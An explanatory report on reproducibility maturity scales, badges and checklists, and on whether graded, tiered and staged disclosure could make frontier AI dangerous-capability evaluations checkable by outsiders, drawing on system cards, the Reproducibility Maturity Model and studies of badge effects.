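# Reproducibility Maturity Levels and the Staged Disclosure of Frontier AI Safety Evaluations

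## What is graded, who sees it, and when?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They publish the findings in a model report, which some companies call a system card or model card. Regulators, customers and researchers then have to decide how far to believe the report. They can seldom repeat the tests, because the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and often the test questions private.

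Researchers who study reproducibility face a milder form of the same difficulty in judging whether a second team can obtain a first team's published result. Several have found a yes-or-no answer too crude and have proposed graded scales. A grade on such a scale, called a maturity level, expresses how fully a team has documented a result and how far others can repeat it. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, proposed one such scale, the Reproducibility Maturity Model (RMM), for software-engineering research that uses language models. Whether a similar scale could also settle what a frontier developer must disclose about its safety tests, to whom and when, is an open question, and no established scheme links maturity levels to disclosure.

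### The parts of an evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. The card includes a simple example of such an evaluation, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, two outside organisations. The test is a set of multiple-choice questions with images.

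Developers test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training and may differ from the version they release. Anthropic ran its biology tests on several checkpoints, including an earlier "helpful-only" version that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It included this version because a model that refuses a virology question scores as badly as one that does not know the answer. Several of the published scores come from the helpful-only version.

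Each question or task is a test item. If items appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the score rises without a matching gain in ability. Results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort the developer uses to draw out the model's full ability. Elicitation has become a larger part of the work. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier tests simply prompted a model as a chatbot user would. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

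An answer key is enough to grade multiple-choice questions, but scores on other tests depend on a scoring guide (a rubric) and on who applies it. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third gave it 0.

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT. Anthropic had decided to call any result notable if it matched or beat the human expert average of 0.221. That figure is a threshold for one test, whereas a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. The relevant capability threshold here, which Anthropic labels CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons. No calculation converts a score of 0.58 into a finding about CB-1. *STREAM (ChemBio)*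 (2025), a proposed standard for what model reports should contain, asks developers to state how strongly each test bears on the capability in question and whether they fixed their thresholds before or after the run. It gives its highest rank to thresholds that would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability with high confidence. For example, failing a very easy test can rule out a capability, though passing it would prove little.

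Anthropic concluded from several results together that the model may cross CB-1, and treated it as though it had. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the company's mark of 0.80. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade the screening of gene-synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic doubts that the test's automatic grading tracks biological success at all.

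Anthropic released the model anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that companies typically assess a model's capabilities first and then the safeguards against them, so a high capability score leads to a review of safeguards and does not necessarily prevent release. Anthropic's safeguards included automatic filters on conversations, limits on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the weights. OpenAI follows a similar order under its *Preparedness Framework*, and does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. People therefore make several judgments between testing and release that the scores don't determine, and an outsider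 who wants to check the decision needs the reasons for those judgments as well as the scores.

### Degrees of reproducibility

An artefact is anything needed to repeat an evaluation, including the code, test items, grading rules, settings and the model itself. How many artefacts a second team needs depends on what it is trying to reproduce.

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) defines an experiment as reproducible if an independent team can reach the same conclusion from the documentation the original team shared. If the original team gets its own result again, that is only repeatability. Gundersen gives the example of comparing programs that read handwritten digits, where a paper might report that a new program makes fewer errors than an old one.

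Gundersen calls an experiment outcome reproducible if a second team gets the same label for every image. The team needs the code, the images and the exact settings, including the seed of the random-number generator, and different hardware can still change some labels. Another team might have the images and a written description but no code. If the program it writes misreads different digits but the error rates still favor the new method, the experiment is analysis reproducible. The loosest degree is interpretation reproducible, where a team with only the description could collect new handwriting, measure performance in another way, and still find the new method better.

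Gundersen separately grades what the original team has shared: text alone (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3), or all of it (R4). Rerunning everything and getting identical output is graded "OR4", and reaching the same conclusion from a description alone is "IR1". A team that reruns the original program repeats any error in it, as Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, while a team that starts from scratch on new data shows that the finding survives a change of code and data. OR4 is therefore not simply better than IR1. Gundersen sees little if any value in running the same program on the same hardware, since only the person running it has changed.

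The vocabulary is inconsistent, which matters to anyone who wants to write a grade into a rule. Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) used "R1" in an earlier survey, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research*, to mean an exact rerun with the same code and data. In the later scheme, "R1" means that a team shared only a description. The Association for Computing Machinery reserves "reproducibility" for a different team using the same set-up, and uses "replicability" when the set-up differs too. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers on reproducibility and found eight different concerns. The most common, in about a fifth of the papers, was how to tell which of two models is better.

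The virology test shows why the degrees matter for safety. Anthropic had recently changed its implementation of the VCT to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models. Under the old implementation, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59 respectively, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, and for its purpose that seems right, because all four scores are more than double the expert average. The conclusion held even though the exact outcome did not repeat. But if the threshold had been 0.57, the new implementation would have moved Opus 5 from above it to below it, and Mythos 5 from below it to above it.

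A competent team can rebuild the method described in the digit paper, but a safety evaluation makes a claim about one particular model, which outsiders have neither the recipe nor the means to rebuild. However thorough the documentation, reproducing the evaluation "from the description alone" still requires access to that model. A customer could write new virology questions and put them to Fable 5.1, but the safeguards would block some of the answers, so the results would reflect the safeguards as well as the model's knowledge.

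### Level, tier and stage

Proposals for graded disclosure tend to use the word "tier", but what it grades varies. Siddiq and colleagues use it for a study's level of reproducibility. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, use it chiefly for the audience, with tiers that run from public release through confidential review to evidence that not even a confidential reviewer may see. OpenAI's "risk tiers" grade how dangerous the model is and are unrelated to disclosure. "Tiered disclosure" could just as naturally describe a timetable.

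The maturity level is a grade for how complete the evidence is. The disclosure tier is the audience that may see it, such as the public, trusted reviewers or the developer alone. The stage is the point in the model's life when disclosure is due, such as internal use, release or a later update. The following invented examples show how a developer could handle a single virology test.

| What the developer hands over | Maturity level | Disclosure tier | Stage |
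|---|---|---|---|
| Items, answer key, prompts, settings, full logs and access to the tested checkpoint | High | One outside reviewer | Before internal use |
| The same package | High | One outside reviewer | A month after release |
| A score and one sentence about the test | Low | The public | Release |
| The complete package, for a test whose items are harmless and a model whose weights anyone can download | High | The public | Release |

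The first two rows differ only in timing, but a reviewer who receives the package a month after release can no longer influence the decision to release. The third row is the most open arrangement for a closed model, yet it gives a reader almost nothing to check. Anthropic's actual VCT result falls somewhere between the rows. It was published with the model, and a reader learns the score, the expert baseline and who made the test, but the accompanying text does not specify which checkpoint produced the score. A single level would obscure these differences in documentation. A maturity profile, which grades each dimension separately, would show that the baseline is well documented and the model version poorly documented.

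Companies already test and disclose in stages. OpenAI required its GPT-6 Astra model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally. Before release, it published an update on the model's cybersecurity abilities and deferred the fuller account of its testing to the launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on September 3. On September 22, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original runs, so copies of the card saved before then have different numbers. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report on all its models. When Mythos 5.1 came out, the latest risk report described the company's models as of July 15, 2026, about seven weeks earlier.

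### When the artefacts cannot be released

Gundersen's types record how much a team shares but not who receives it. That is enough in most computing research, where sharing code means posting it for anyone to download. For a frontier model, the level of sharing and the audience need to be recorded separately, because public release carries risks. The weights are valuable and open to misuse, and publishing the test items risks contamination. Some items are also an information hazard, meaning that true information could cause harm if it became known.

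Vishwarupe and colleagues list what a reader would need to check various safety claims and what developers usually leave out. For example, to check a claim that outside testers found no increase in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear danger above some threshold, a reader would need the testers' protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the test set. They write that developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons, whereas standard results in image recognition come with code, weights and a fixed test set. They call this pattern, in which the more consequential a claim is, the less of it others can reproduce, an "evidential inversion". Their ranking rests on surveys of company transparency and their own judgment, and nobody has tried to rerun a sample of each kind of claim and counted the successes. Their main example is still hard to dismiss. Claude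 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a public technical report, a risk assessment and independent testing by the UK AI Security Institute, but outsiders still could not reproduce the results that bore on safety.

They object to the habit of treating public release as the only way to share. Gundersen's definition doesn't require public release, only an independent team with the documentation, so one reviewer in a locked room could satisfy it. Everyone else would then have to rely on an attestation, a statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld material and reports what it found.

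## How do reproducibility maturity levels work?

The Reproducibility Maturity Model grades a study on five axes and places it at one of four levels, from RMM-0 to RMM-3. Siddiq and colleagues wrote it for conferences that award badges to papers whose code and data pass review. They object that reviewers only check whether the code and data work at the time of the review, while other researchers may need them years later. They want a grade that also reflects how long a result will stay repeatable.

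### Five axes and four levels

Accessibility covers whether other people can get the datasets, code and models, and whether these will remain available. Environment specification covers the operating system, software libraries and hardware that the experiment needs. Versioning rigor covers whether a study pins every component, meaning that it records the exact version instead of a label such as "the latest GPT". Execution fidelity depends on whether a second team can run the whole experiment from scripts or from a container, which packages a program with the software it needs. Legal openness concerns licences, because a team may have a copy of some code without the right to reuse or share it.

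Siddiq and colleagues give criteria for each axis at the first three levels:

| Axis | RMM-0, minimal | RMM-1, operational | RMM-2, durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Nothing, or fragments behind private or dead links | Part of the code, data or models, on fragile links such as a personal cloud folder | Everything in a permanent archive, with a clear map from files to experiments |
| Environment specification | Little or no detail | Basic installation steps and an incomplete list of requirements | A complete, machine-readable list of operating system, libraries and hardware |
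| Versioning rigor | No versions, or whichever is latest | Versions for some components | Exact versions for datasets, models and software at every layer |
| Execution fidelity | A description in prose | Scripts that run with manual work | An automated pipeline or container that recreates the results from scratch |
| Legal openness | No licence, or an unclear one | Licences for some components | Compatible licences for everything needed, allowing reuse and redistribution |

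RMM-3 has no column because it adds no new criteria for the artefacts. A study reaches it when it meets every RMM-2 criterion and an outside group has rerun the full experiment without modifying the artefacts or getting help from the authors. Siddiq and colleagues treat this level as optional because it takes far more work than a normal publication.

RMM-0 to RMM-2 therefore describe what the authors shared, while RMM-3 records what another team did. Gundersen grades the two separately. On the RMM's single scale, the original study's level does not rise if another team writes its own code from a good description and reaches the same conclusion, although many scientists would find that more convincing than a rerun.

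The standard for a successful rerun is also unclear. The description of RMM-3 refers to reproducing the "key findings", but its checklist requires reviewers to reproduce the results "exactly". Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so many sound studies that meet the first standard would fail the second.

A study must satisfy all five axes to reach RMM-2. Siddiq and colleagues don't explain how to grade a study that is durable on four axes and minimal on the fifth, but the weak axis keeps it below RMM-2. A team could archive its data, pin every version and build a working container, but still miss RMM-2 because it forgot to attach a licence. Someone who sees only the final grade could not tell that study from one with half its code missing, whereas a maturity profile would show the difference.

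### The survey behind the model

The RMM came out of a survey of 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 that applied language models to software engineering. Of these, 394 came from an earlier literature review and 246 from three leading conferences. Two of the survey's authors read each paper, opened any repository it linked to and looked for one or more of seven kinds of defect, which they call "reproducibility smells".

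| Defect | Typical signs | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | Commercial models, restrictive or missing licences | 230 | 35.9% |
| Code and execution | No code, dead links, missing scripts | 227 | 35.5% |
| Versioning | Unpinned software, vague model names | 206 | 32.2% |
| Environment and tooling | No list of required software | 135 | 21.1% |
| Model | No weights, prompts or settings | 59 | 9.2% |
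| Data | Unavailable or poorly described datasets | 51 | 8.0% |
| Documentation | Missing or vague instructions | 23 | 3.6% |
| None of these | | 85 | 13.3% |

Over time, the balance shifted from defects that authors can fix towards defects that come with commercial models. Code defects fell from 44.1% of papers in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. Access and legal defects rose from 28.7% in 2023 to 49.6% in 2024, then fell to 40.2% in 2025. Versioning defects rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise to researchers' growing reliance on models available only through a company's servers. That is plausible, but some of the shift may reflect where the papers appeared, because the later papers come mainly from the three conferences and the earlier ones from a wider mix of journals, conferences and preprints.

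Using a proprietary service or a private model counts as an access defect, however carefully the authors describe what they did. Part of the 35.9% therefore reflects how many researchers used closed models, so the figure can't be read as a rate of carelessness.

### Do the data fit the model?

Siddiq and colleagues call the five axes "orthogonal", which suggests that you can't predict a study's grade on one axis from its grade on another. They did not grade the 640 papers on the axes, so their data allow only an indirect test, but the defects they counted tend to occur together. All 51 papers with a data defect also had a code defect. If the two were unrelated, only about 18 would have. Access and legal defects coincided with environment defects in 80 papers, compared with about 49 expected by chance.

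Some pairs of defects show no such link. Code and environment defects, for example, occurred together in 45 papers, slightly fewer than the about 48 expected by chance, although Siddiq and colleagues list this pair among their meaningful overlaps.

Part of the clustering comes from the counting method. A paper that used a dataset without giving its version counted as having both a data defect and a versioning defect. The RMM's axes can cause the same double counting, since a team that posts no code gets the bottom grade for both accessibility and execution fidelity. Adding the five grades into a total would penalize the team twice for one omission.

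The axes overlap only weakly. The strongest correlation that Siddiq and colleagues report, between code and data defects, is 0.40 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most are weaker. A study's poor result on one axis is therefore a weak predictor of its results on the others, so a profile of separate grades keeps information that a single level loses. Because the axes are still somewhat correlated, "distinct" would describe them better than "orthogonal".

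A larger problem is that the 85 papers with no defects may not all fit their description. Siddiq and colleagues present them as the exemplars of RMM-2, with artefacts that are "fully runnable, containerized, versioned, and legally open". Only 33 of the 640 papers supported Docker, the most widely used container software, so at least 52 of the 85 had no Docker container. Some of these may have used other container software. Others could still qualify under the reviewers' checklist, which accepts an automated pipeline in place of a container, but they would not be "containerized".

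RMM-2 requires a complete environment specification that includes hardware, but only 68 of the 640 papers mentioned their hardware. By this count, at most 10.6% of the sample could have reached RMM-2, and at least 17 of the 85 exemplars must have failed the environment criterion. Strictly requiring a Docker container would lower that maximum to 5.2%.

The mismatch arises because the survey and the model apply different standards, so a paper could have none of the survey's listed defects and still fall well short of "complete" on an axis. Prompts are another example. According to Siddiq and colleagues, 199 papers did not give their exact prompt templates, but only 59 had a model defect, the category that is supposed to include missing prompts. Some of the 199 may have trained models for a task without prompting them. The 13.3% is the share of papers in which two experienced reviewers found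 nothing wrong, and nobody has measured the share that meets RMM-2.

The RMM also has no separate axis for prompts and settings. Execution fidelity covers them indirectly when the authors share everything, because a runnable pipeline contains them. If the pipeline stays private, none of the other four axes clearly requires the authors to describe how they prompted the model. This is a serious gap for dangerous-capability evaluations, whose results depend on elicitation.

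Siddiq and colleagues inspected the artefacts without running them, which can make a study look more reproducible than it is. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to run the artefacts they examined. They began with 69 studies that used OpenAI's models, 18 of which had artefacts that looked complete at first. Only five of those were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none.

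One of the studies that could not be reproduced had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of programs from Python into other languages, but did not say which version of GPT-4 it had used. Angermeir and colleagues chose a version that was still available, ran the experiment 15 times and never got above 56%. They can't tell how much of the gap is due to the version. If the paper had named the exact version, they could at least have tried it, provided OpenAI still offered it.

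### Medals, badges and lists of changes

Other schemes grade reproducibility more simply, or record it without grading. One scale for machine learning in the life sciences measures reproducibility by the time a second team would need to reproduce the work, from "forever" down to zero. Its bronze standard requires authors to publish their data, trained models and code. Silver also requires them to make the required software installable with one command, document the order of the steps and the computer they used, and remove randomness from the analysis. Gold requires that a single command repeat the whole analysis. The scale is easier to apply than the RMM, but a study of a closed model cannot earn even bronze.

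The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose badges many computing conferences use, has no single ladder. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines three independent categories, and a paper can hold a badge in any or all of them:

- "Artifacts Available" means that the authors have put relevant artefacts in a permanent public archive. The artefacts may be incomplete, and nobody need have checked that they work.
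- "Artifacts Evaluated" means that reviewers have examined the artefacts. At the "Functional" grade they found them documented, consistent with the paper, complete and able to run. "Reusable" artefacts are also good enough for others to build on.
- "Results Validated" means that another team has obtained the main results.

The last category also has two grades, and ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped their names. "Results Reproduced" now means that the other team used the authors' artefacts, and "Results Replicated" means that it built its own. The same word can therefore mean different things on a badge from 2019 and one from 2021. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that follows ACM's rules, notes that its ordinary reviews can never lead to "Replicated", because reviewers work with what the authors submit.

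Two features of the badges matter for closed models. A paper can earn "Artifacts Evaluated" for artefacts that only the reviewers have seen, and ACM lets authors leave out proprietary components if they document the gap, explain how to obtain what is missing and supply stand-ins for private data. At least one venue, an IEEE security conference held in San Francisco in May 2026, went further. It let authors submit proprietary models for review and gave reviewers no right to keep or publish them, though it expected authors to release meaningful parts afterwards. The badges thus separate an artefact's quality from who may see it. The RMM combines the two, because its criteria for accessibility and legal openness largely concern how many people can obtain and share the artefacts.

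ACM also has a more practical test than RMM-3's requirement to reproduce results "exactly". A second team's results must agree with the original ones within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and any differences must not change the paper's main claims.

PRIMAD lists the parts of a computational experiment that can change between a study and its repetition, but awards no grades. It came out of a 2016 seminar that Freire, Fuhr and Rauber (2016) describe in *Reproducibility of Data-Oriented Experiments in e-Science*. The letters stand for platform, research objective, implementation, method, actor and data. In *Systematically Examining Reproducibility*, Aloqalaa, Soiland-Reyes and Goble (2024) explain what each change can show. Running the same code on a different computer shows whether it is portable. Rewriting the code for the same method can expose programming errors, and using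 new data shows how far a finding extends. If only the people change, the repetition is an independent check.

This vocabulary helps explain differences between scores. When Anthropic changed its implementation of the virology test, two models swapped places in the ranking. In PRIMAD's terms, the implementation changed while the method and data stayed the same, so the code is the obvious place to look for the cause. However, PRIMAD predates today's language models, and none of its six parts clearly covers the model under test. If a company changes a model but keeps its name, an outsider may believe that nothing changed between two runs.

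Aloqalaa and colleagues used PRIMAD to examine a documentation format that the US Food and Drug Administration promotes for genetic analyses. Their test case was a published record, in that format, of how the hepatitis C virus resists a combination of drugs. The record was detailed in most respects, listing 24 parameters for one step of the analysis and 32 for the other. But the files were on a specialised platform, the researchers needed an account and the authors' consent to open them, and some links led to empty pages. They concluded that nobody could repeat the analysis outside that platform.

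### Grading an evaluation of a closed model

The following example is invented. A developer tests a closed model on a set of security tasks that are safe to publish. It puts the tasks, grading rules, prompts, settings and full logs in a permanent archive under open licences. The test program comes in a container. The developer gives a unique identifier for the checkpoint it tested and lists the hardware and software it ran the model on. It withholds only the weights. By the RMM's criteria, the best grades this evaluation could get are these:

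| Axis | Best grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 1 | The model is in no public archive |
| Environment specification | 2 | The developer can describe its systems without releasing the weights |
| Versioning rigor | 2 | An exact identifier is enough |
| Execution fidelity | 1, or 2 for as long as outsiders can query the tested checkpoint | The container does nothing without a model to test |
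| Legal openness | 1 | Nobody else may redistribute the weights |

An evaluation of a closed model fails RMM-2 on accessibility and legal openness, however good the documentation is. RMM-2 requires everything needed to reproduce the result, including the model, to be permanently hosted and licensed for redistribution, and a closed model is by definition neither.

Environment specification is still possible when a model's weights are withheld, because it requires only a description. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a model's behaviour can depend on the hardware, the software versions and quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Companies rarely disclose any of these for closed models. They may also add hidden instructions, filters or other components,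 so a customer's results reflect more than the model itself. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes audit questions about such gaps, for instance whether a provider reveals the quantization format and keeps a record of past deployments. A developer could answer all of them without releasing the weights, though it might regard some of the details as trade secrets.

A paper can also state which version of a model was tested. Papers often omit this, but much of the problem is easy to fix because adding a version takes only a few words. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. The omission can matter a great deal. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4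 shifted by as much as 60% between versions within three months in 2023.

But an outsider cannot confirm that a version number still refers to the same model. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the output of a pinned model, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has clearly shown how well it keeps this promise. Anyone who downloads an open model has a fixed copy, whereas the top versioning grade for a closed model depends on trusting the developer, and the RMM has no way to record this difference.

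Execution fidelity depends on continued access to the tested checkpoint. Outsiders can run the container and compare scores while the developer lets them query the checkpoint, but that access tends to end. Dong and colleagues found that, by June 2026, 34.3% of the papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic relied on at least one that the company had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a provider withdrew four of the study's eight model variants only a month after the measurements. It recommends treating the raw output of each run as the main artefact and dating every measurement. This preserves the evidence, but a second team still can't repeat the run without the model.

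Many safety evaluations test models that outsiders can never access, even temporarily. For example, several of Anthropic's biology scores came from a helpful-only checkpoint that customers did not receive. If the test items are also private, outsiders have neither the questions nor the model, so the published container has nothing to run. Execution fidelity is then at most 1, and only on a generous reading.

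With three axes at 1, the evaluation as a whole cannot reach RMM-2. It may not even qualify for RMM-1, because the first item on the RMM-0 checklist is whether any artefacts are inaccessible or missing, and one of this evaluation's artefacts is. A developer that published only a score would also get RMM-0. The single level therefore separates an excellent report from an almost empty one by at most one step, whereas the profile would show a difference on every axis.

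RMM-3 is also out of reach, because it requires RMM-2. Even if an outside laboratory got confidential access to the checkpoint, reran every task and obtained the same scores, the grade would not rise. The same rerun would meet ACM's definition of "Results Reproduced", which requires a different team and the authors' artefacts but does not require the artefacts to be public.

Siddiq and colleagues recognise that one standard does not suit both open and proprietary models. They suggest a "dual-track" system in which researchers studying a proprietary model report its version, access date and settings, and also run the experiment on at least one open model. In a safety evaluation, outsiders could use the open model to check that the test program and grading work as described, but they still couldn't check the proprietary model's score, which is the one that bears on the decision to release.

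## Do grades and badges make research more reproducible?

Siddiq and colleagues did not assign RMM levels to the papers they surveyed, so nobody knows yet whether a study at a higher level is easier to repeat. There is more evidence on badges and checklists. Some researchers have measured whether authors share more when a journal offers a badge, and others have tried to rerun work that had a badge.

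### Badged papers in the 640-paper survey

Only 63 of the 640 papers had a badge, and 34 of those appeared in 2025. All 169 papers from that year come from two software-engineering conferences that offer badges, so they allow a fairer comparison than the more varied papers from earlier years.

| Defect in 2025 papers | With a badge (34) | Without a badge (135) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioning | 17 (50%) | 52 (39%) | 69 (41%) |
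| Code and execution | 7 (21%) | 46 (34%) | 53 (31%) |
| Access and legal | 6 (18%) | 62 (46%) | 68 (40%) |
| Environment and tooling | 4 (12%) | 33 (24%) | 37 (22%) |

The badged papers did better on every measure here except versioning, but the groups are so small that most of the differences are unreliable. If four more badged papers had pinned their versions, the two versioning rates would have been almost equal. Only the gap in access and legal defects is statistically significant at the 5% level.

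Even that gap doesn't show that badges improve licensing. Authors choose whether to apply for a badge, and careful authors may apply more often. Closed models may also contribute to the gap, because the survey counts using one as an access defect, and a team that cannot share everything may see less point in applying. Siddiq and colleagues describe the analysis as associational.

Papers with higher badges didn't have fewer defects either. One of the 12 papers with only the "Available" badge had a code defect, compared with five of the 17 that also had "Reusable". This doesn't support the ranking, but it isn't evidence that the higher badge is worse, because a gap that wide would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

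Siddiq and colleagues also write that over 40% of the "functional" artefacts from 2024 and 2025 "fail within months", and use this to argue for the RMM. Their method cannot support the claim, because they neither ran the artefacts nor checked later whether any had stopped working. The figure may come from versioning defects, which affected 11 (46%) of the 24 papers from those two years that had the "Functional" badge. An unpinned library makes a later failure more likely, but the program may keep working for years.

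### Do badges change what authors share?

In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began offering authors one badge for posting their data in an open repository and another for posting their materials, such as survey questions. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared the journal's articles from the two years before the change with those from the 17 months after it, and also followed four psychology journals that offered no badges. The share of *Psychological Science* articles that reported open data rose from 2.5% before the badges to 22.8% after, and reached 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the other journals it fell from 3.3% to 2.1%.

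Articles sometimes promise data that nobody can find, so Kidwell and colleagues followed the links and inspected the files. These are the results for articles that reported data on a website or in a repository:

| The data were | Badge earned (46 articles) | Same journal and period, no badge (18) | Journals without badges (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually available | 100% | 78% | 41% |
| The data described | 91% | 72% | 27% |
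| Usable | 76% | 56% | 22% |
| Complete | 83% | 39% | 16% |

The comparison journals make it hard to explain the rise as a general trend in psychology. But Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* that *Psychological Science* also removed word limits on methods and results around the same time, and asked authors to disclose any data they had excluded. The new rules may have attracted researchers who already shared their data. Kidwell and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because so few psychologists shared data beforehand. Their case that badges caused much of the increase is strong but not conclusive.

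There has been one randomised trial, which avoids these problems. In *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) randomly assigned 160 papers under review at a medical journal to two groups. Authors in both groups received an email about data sharing, but only one group's email offered a badge. After the journal rejected some papers, 57 remained in the group offered a badge and 54 in the other. In each group, authors shared the data for two papers.

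The odds ratio was 0.9, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.0. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a useful effect. The team had planned for 171 papers per group but recruited 80. Even so, the trial would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one in psychology. If the offer had raised sharing to 37.5%, about 21 of the 57 papers would have shared data, but only two did.

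The medical authors may have been less able to share data. About 40% of the papers in each group stated that there were no additional data to share, and another 56% offered data only on request. Patient confidentiality limits what medical researchers can post. An email to individual authors is also a weaker incentive than a policy that a whole journal advertises.

Other results suggest the effect depends on the setting. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2018) found that badges at a statistics journal were associated with a 7.6% increase in data sharing and no change in code sharing. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues also cite a later study of *Psychological Science* in which the rise stopped in 2016.

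Requiring open data seems to do more than awarding badges for it. When the journal *Cognition* made open data mandatory, the share of articles stating that their data were available rose from 25% to 78%, according to *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*. Among those articles, the share whose data looked reusable rose from 22% to 62%. So about 6% of all articles had reusable data before the rule, and 49% did after it. In the first 17 months of badges at *Psychological Science*, only about 14% of articles came with usable data, by slightly different criteria.

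Machine-learning conferences mostly use checklists. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes how NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, introduced a code submission policy, a community challenge to reproduce papers, and a mandatory checklist for authors in 2019. Siddiq and colleagues credit checklists at NeurIPS and a similar conference with getting more authors to share code and details of their methods. Because NeurIPS introduced all three measures together, comparing its papers from before and after the change cannot isolate the checklist's effect.

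### What happened when others reran badged work

Hardwicke and colleagues repeated analyses from 25 *Psychological Science* articles that had earned the open-data badge in 2014 and 2015. They chose articles whose data Kidwell's team had already found to be accessible, correct, complete and understandable. From each, they picked a straightforward finding, usually reported in two or three paragraphs, and reran the analysis on the original data.

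The team could reproduce all the numbers in nine articles without help, and in six more after the original authors explained something. In the other ten, at least one number stayed more than 10% off or the team lacked the information to finish. Only 37 of the 789 numbers they checked (5%) were still more than 10% off at the end, and none of the errors seemed to affect an article's conclusions. The problem was usually an unclear description of the analysis, such as an unnamed statistical test or an unreported exclusion of data.

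By April 2019 the badge was so common that all 14 research articles in one issue had it, so it couldn't help a reader choose between them. *What's in a badge?* (Crüwell, Apthorp and Baker, 2023) reports attempts by at least three researchers to reproduce each article without help from its authors. They rated one article exactly reproducible and three more essentially so, with small deviations. They got partial matches for six, few matches for another, and none for the remaining three. Some data had been posted for all 14 articles, but no analysis code had been posted for at least six.

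Software artefacts have fared no better. Angermeir and colleagues, who mostly failed to rerun studies of OpenAI's models, also checked whether badges predicted success. A year after the conferences awarded "Reusable" badges, eight of the 16 artefacts no longer met ACM's requirements, or never had. Of those eight, four were incomplete, three did not work and one had inadequate instructions. (The breakdown of the 16 by conference adds up to only 15.) The program-translation study that the team failed to reproduce had a badge.

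Such failures could mean that the reviewers were careless or that the artefacts had decayed since the review. Angermeir and colleagues cannot tell which, but they report that most of the artefacts had not changed since the conferences. If a file is missing from an unchanged repository, it was probably missing when the reviewers looked. Decay better explains the artefacts that did not work, because software libraries change and companies withdraw models.

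The largest set of reruns covers artefacts (packages of code and data) with and without badges. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 650 hours on 100 artefacts from a leading conference, published between 2015 and 2024. They got 40 to run fully and 24 in part. Only 14 reproduced the original results. Over the decade, the share of papers linking to an artefact rose from 56% to 91%, but newer artefacts were not consistently easier to run. Eight of the 11 from 2021 ran fully, compared with only seven of the 22 from 2024.

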